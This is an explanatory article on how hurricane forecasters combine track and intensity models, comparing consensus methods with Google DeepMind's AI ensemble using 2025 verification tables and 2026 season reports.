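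The same correlation fits a later result. In the western Pacific in 2002, Goerss and colleagues found an average three-day error of 357 km for a consensus of two models and 309 km for a consensus of up to eight, a reduction of 13%. The formula also gives a 13% reduction. The match may be partly luck, because the models were not equally accurate and the larger consensus covered more cases.

The larger pool also made a consensus forecast available more often, since a consensus needed at least two models to arrive on time. Forecasters had a three-day consensus 84% of the time with two models in the pool and 97% of the time with eight.

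### The European model's lead

In *Record-setting performance of the ECMWF IFS in medium-range tropical cyclone track prediction*, Fiorino (2009) reviewed three-day track forecasts since the early 1990s. Individual models were typically 15 to 20% worse than the consensus over periods of five to ten years, and none had been more than 10% better than the consensus in a single year and ocean basin. But after ECMWF changed how its model represented convection in November 2007, the model's three-day track forecasts were about 20% better than the consensus worldwide. A version from before early 2006 had been 15 to 20% worse than the consensus.

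Fiorino gives two conditions for a good consensus, both from Goerss. The models' errors must not be too closely correlated, and all the models must be nearly as accurate as the best one. The second condition is fairly strict. If the errors of two forecasts have a correlation of one half, their simple average beats the better forecast only when the worse one's typical error is less than about 30% larger.

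The European model later lost its lead over the consensus. Cangialosi and colleagues found that over the 2023–25 Atlantic seasons it was still the best individual model, but was about 5% less skillful than the main consensus models at most ranges. A forecaster who had permanently replaced the consensus with the European model in 2009 would eventually have made slightly less accurate forecasts.

### Three kinds of consensus

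TVCA is the simplest of the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) main track consensus models. It averages the tracks of whichever members are available, as long as there are at least two. The eastern Pacific version is TVCE. According to *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, the members in June 2026 were the ECMWF and Met Office global models, two regional hurricane models, the mean of the US global ensemble and the newly added Google DeepMind model.

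The Florida State superensemble, FSSE, uses regression weights. Krishnamurti and colleagues (2003) explain that the name "superensemble" refers to its having more skill than any of its members. Let $\bar O$ be the average outcome over a set of past forecasts and $\bar F_i$ the average forecast of model $i$ over the same cases. The combined forecast is

$$S = \bar O + \sum_i a_i\,(F_i - \bar F_i)$$

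where least squares chooses the weights $a_i$. Subtracting each model's own average removes its bias. Suppose past storms moved 300 miles north on average, while model A forecast 320 and model B forecast 290. Today A forecasts 420 miles and B forecasts 350, which are 100 and 60 more than their averages. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the superensemble forecasts 300 + 60 + 18 = 378 miles. As in Granger and Ramanathan's unrestricted regression, the weights don't have to sum to one.

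The Center's corrected consensus, HCCA, also weights its members by past performance and is designed to correct their biases. Its eleven listed members include the ECMWF model, the GFS and several hurricane models.

Over 2023–25, all three had about the same skill in forecasting Atlantic tracks, and the simple average was slightly better at the longer ranges. Fiorino had also found that a simple average did as well as or better than more elaborate schemes. Both results are examples of the combination puzzle, although results for a single season can differ considerably.

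### The 2025 Atlantic season

The Center compared its models on the same set of forecasts. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles. GDMI is the version of Google DeepMind's forecast that the Center used.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| ECMWF model (EMXI) | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
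| Simple average (TVCA) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Superensemble (FSSE) | 35.0 | 58.5 | 95.7 | 145.9 | 229.3 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

At 48 hours, combining the older models reduced the error, as expected. The simple average's error was 8% smaller than that of ECMWF, the best single physics model, and HCCA reduced the error by another 13%. The Center's forecasters, who see all these models before issuing the official forecast, did better still. But GDMI's error was 16% smaller than theirs and 31% smaller than the simple average's.

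Cangialosi and colleagues describe GDMI as only slightly better than the official forecast at 12 to 72 hours. They compared skill, which makes the gap look smaller than comparing errors would. The baseline's 48-hour error was 191 nautical miles, so cutting the forecast error by 16% raises skill only from 74% to 78%.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the model with up to an extra day of warning. The Atlantic results support this when GDMI is compared with the best single physics model, since its error at 72 hours was about the same as the ECMWF model's at 48. But the gain over the best consensus, HCCA, was about half a day, with GDMI's error of 66.5 at 72 hours close to HCCA's 66.3 at 60.

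Part of GDMI's lead over the ECMWF model may come from more recent data. The Center lists GDMI as running every six hours and the ECMWF model every twelve, so about half of the ECMWF forecasts would have been six hours older. The ECMWF model's error grew by about 1.5 nautical miles an hour between 48 and 60 hours, so the older runs might explain about 5 nautical miles of GDMI's 24-nautical-mile lead at 48 hours.

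At 96 hours the simple average had a mean error of 139.6 nautical miles, compared with 126.2 for the ECMWF model. One poor member can cause this, such as the GFS, which had an error of 221.3. The Center also lists a consensus that averages only the GFS and the ECMWF model. If mean errors combined like root mean squared errors, and the two models' errors were unrelated, this average would have missed by about 127 nautical miles, no better than the ECMWF model alone. Under the same assumption about how errors combine, but with a correlation of one half, it would have missed by about 152.

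A bad model does less damage in a larger pool, but it still shifts the average. If four models are exactly right and a fifth misses by 500 miles, the average of all five misses by 100 miles. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic errors by roughly 20 to 30% at four to seven days, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The 2026 version of TVCA excludes the single GFS run but includes the mean of the US global ensemble, which had an error of 146.4 at 96 hours.

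Whether fitted weights beat the simple average depended on the method and the forecast range. HCCA beat the simple average at every range, including by 14% at 120 hours. The superensemble was slightly better than the simple average up to 72 hours, but its error was 21% larger at 120 hours.

HCCA also beat GDMI at 120 hours, 162.4 to 173.1, but there were only 59 forecasts at that range. The Center issues a forecast every six hours, so many of them covered nearly the same days of the same storm. The comparison also leaves out the first two of the season's 13 named storms, because GDMI was not yet available. One or two storms could have changed the order at 120 hours. GDMI's lead at 48 hours was larger in percentage terms and was based on more forecasts.

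### One model but many runs

GDMI is the mean of 50 forecasts from Google DeepMind's model, so its success is evidence that one model can beat a pool of different models, but not that a single run can.

Leith's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the averaging helped. In a perfect ensemble of 50, a random member's typical error is 1.4 times that of the mean. If GDMI's ensemble had been perfect, a random member would typically have missed by about 58 nautical miles at 48 hours, slightly less than TVCA's 60.1 but more than HCCA's 52.5. This probably overstates the benefit of averaging, because a model trained to give one best forecast would beat a random member.

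Averaging many runs can't explain the whole lead, however. The mean of the 31-member US global ensemble had an error of 68.4 at 48 hours, which was better than the single GFS run's 78.9 but much worse than GDMI's error. The underlying AI model must also be very good at forecasting tracks.

The model uses a design called a functional generative network (FGN) and learned from ECMWF's reconstructions of past weather and a worldwide archive of past storms. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the paper that introduced FGN, compares its mean track with GenCast's, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble. FGN had an advantage of about a day in lead time at ranges of 3 to 5.5 days. FGN uses 6-hour steps and GenCast uses 12-hour steps, which makes storms easier to follow in FGN's output. But a version of FGN with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast at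 ranges of two days or more, so most of the gain came from better forecasts.

The members are also useful separately. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested FGN on 41 storms from 2025 and found that for about 90% of them, it gave the observed positions a higher probability density than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. In 2026 Google DeepMind increased the number of available members from 50 to 1,000. By Leith's formula, this would lower the typical error of the mean by only about 1%, but it could help estimate the chance of rare outcomes, such as a storm turning towards a city.

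### The eastern Pacific

The same comparison for the eastern Pacific in 2025 gives a second test on different storms. It leaves out the first five, for which GDMI was not available.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF model (EMXI) | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| Simple average (TVCE) | 26.8 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 91.4 | 128.3 |
| Superensemble (FSSE) | 26.9 | 41.0 | 56.7 | 83.8 | 128.6 |
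| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| Official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

Here the simple average beat every physics model at every forecast range. The GFS's error at 96 hours was only 19% larger than the ECMWF model's, compared with 75% larger in the Atlantic. This fits the condition that the models being averaged should be about equally accurate.

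In the Pacific, GDMI was slightly worse than all three consensus models at 24 hours, but its error was 30% smaller than HCCA's at 96 hours. In the Atlantic, its advantage was largest at the shorter ranges and disappeared by 120 hours. GDMI was therefore the best track model overall in both basins, but the ranges at which it was preferable differed. A rule such as "use GDMI up to four days and HCCA after that" would have worked for the 2025 Atlantic season but failed in the Pacific.

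### Intensity

Forecasters also have to predict a storm's strongest winds. The case for GDMI is weaker here, based on the average errors for 2025 (in knots). HFAI is a US regional hurricane model with a very fine grid around the storm, and IVCN is a simple average of several intensity models. The baseline is a statistical model like the one for tracks.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 48 hours | Atlantic, 96 hours | Pacific, 48 hours | Pacific, 96 hours |
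|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.9 | 35.0 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| ECMWF model (EMXI) | 24.3 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Hurricane model (HFAI) | 15.5 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Simple average (IVCN) | 15.0 | 20.2 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 14.9 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| Official forecast | 13.1 | 17.2 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 12.3 | 17.3 | 11.5 | 15.9 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI beat the consensus models at these ranges and was about as good as the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, HCCA beat GDMI at every range from 12 to 120 hours. The single hurricane model, HFAI, was the best there at 96 hours, but that result is based on only 66 forecasts.

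Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model was very good at forecasting hurricane tracks in 2025 but had no skill for intensity. The model was trained on coarse reconstructions of past weather, and its forecasts tended to weaken hurricanes too quickly. Google DeepMind avoided much of this problem by also training its model on the recorded wind speeds of past storms. Because a model can be good at forecasting track and useless for intensity, anyone building a consensus has to choose its models separately for each.

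The hardest cases are storms that strengthen very quickly, by at least 30 knots in a day. In 2025, GDMI's ensemble gave the best probabilities of this two to three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter ranges. The Center's forecasters detected more of the episodes of rapid strengthening in 2023–25 than the models did.

### The 2026 season

Choosing GDMI for tracks based on its 2025 record would have worked well in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. GDMI had smaller track errors than any other publicly available model and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. For intensity, HCCA was the best, and GDMI was about level with the official forecast.

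*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that GDMI was still ahead of the official track forecast for the season by mid-October. The Center released its full verification of the 2025 season in March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are probably months away.

Most of the new evidence comes from the Pacific. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026), while the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The Pacific's larger share may help explain the split between track and intensity, since in the Pacific in 2025 GDMI was already strongest on five-day tracks and HCCA was already better on intensity.

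A consensus can go wrong when a whole group of models misses in the same direction, as happened with Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, in October 2026. The physics ensembles from ECMWF and the US predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also did much better than the physics ones.

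Averaging the AI and physics models would have put the landfall between the two groups' predictions. That would have been less accurate than relying on the AI models, but reasonable for someone who did not know which group to trust. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center's forecast, which blends several models, was better than GDMI on Isaias's intensity.

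### Forecasts that stay steady

Users need forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A city that orders an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later if a new model run shifts the predicted track. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts changed from one issue to the next in 2023–25. The official forecast was steadier and more accurate than the GFS, the ECMWF model, the Met Office model and HCCA. It was about as accurate as TVCA but steadier.

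Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost main islands of Hawaii in September 2026, was a similar test for GDMI. GDMI had the smallest track errors of any model, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth, while the official forecast shifted gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Forecasters can keep their forecasts steadier by moving only part of the way towards each new model run, as exponential smoothing does with each new outcome. If successive runs put the landfall at mile 0, 60, 0 and 60 along a coast, a forecaster who moves halfway each time will forecast 0, 30, 15 and 37.5, and the largest jump will be 30 miles instead of 60. This is also a kind of pooling, since each forecast is a weighted average of the latest run and earlier ones. But if the first shift was real and the runs stay at 60, the forecaster will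 be 30 miles behind at first and 15 miles behind six hours later. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, which may be one reason GDMI's average errors are smaller than the official ones.

The National Hurricane Center still recommends its official forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett argues that over many storms it is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That was true of the physics models, but in 2025 GDMI predicted tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times in both basins. His claim about consistency is easier to defend.

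### Adding the winner to the pool

The Center responded to GDMI's success by adding the model to the consensus. In April, CIRA (2026), a research institute at Colorado State University, described work with the Center to rebuild both the simple averages and HCCA to include GDMI. By June, GDMI was a member of the simple averages for track and intensity, but it was not among HCCA's listed members. If that was still true in September, HCCA's lead on intensity meant that a pool of older models had beaten the best new one. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, named GDMI and HCCA as two of the best models for track and intensity.

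A simple average gives a much better member too little weight. In the six-member TVCA, GDMI counts for one sixth. Suppose the average of the other five has a 48-hour error of 60.1 nautical miles, the same as TVCA's in the Atlantic in 2025, and that its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with GDMI's. If we again treat mean errors as root mean squared errors, adding GDMI lowers the error of the average to about 54 nautical miles. That is a 10% improvement, but GDMI alone had an error of 41.4.

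With the best weights, the old pool would get only 17%, and the error would fall to 40.5, barely lower than GDMI's. If the correlation were above 0.69, the old pool would get no positive weight. With the same correlation of one half, averaging would have helped much more at 120 hours, because GDMI and HCCA were about equally accurate. Their simple average would have had an error of about 145, compared with 162 for HCCA and 173 for GDMI.

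Nobody has published the correlation between GDMI's errors and those of the consensus, so these figures are only illustrations. Hogsett thinks AI and physics models complement each other because they make different types of errors. But GDMI starts from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions and was trained on reconstructions made with ECMWF's physics model, so it probably shares some errors with physics models.

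HCCA weights members by past performance, so it could in principle give GDMI more than an equal share. But GDMI had only one season in operation before 2026, and that record covers two versions because in September 2025 Google changed the software that tracks storms in the model's output. Running the current version on past storms would provide a longer record, but only storms that were not in its training data would give a fair test.
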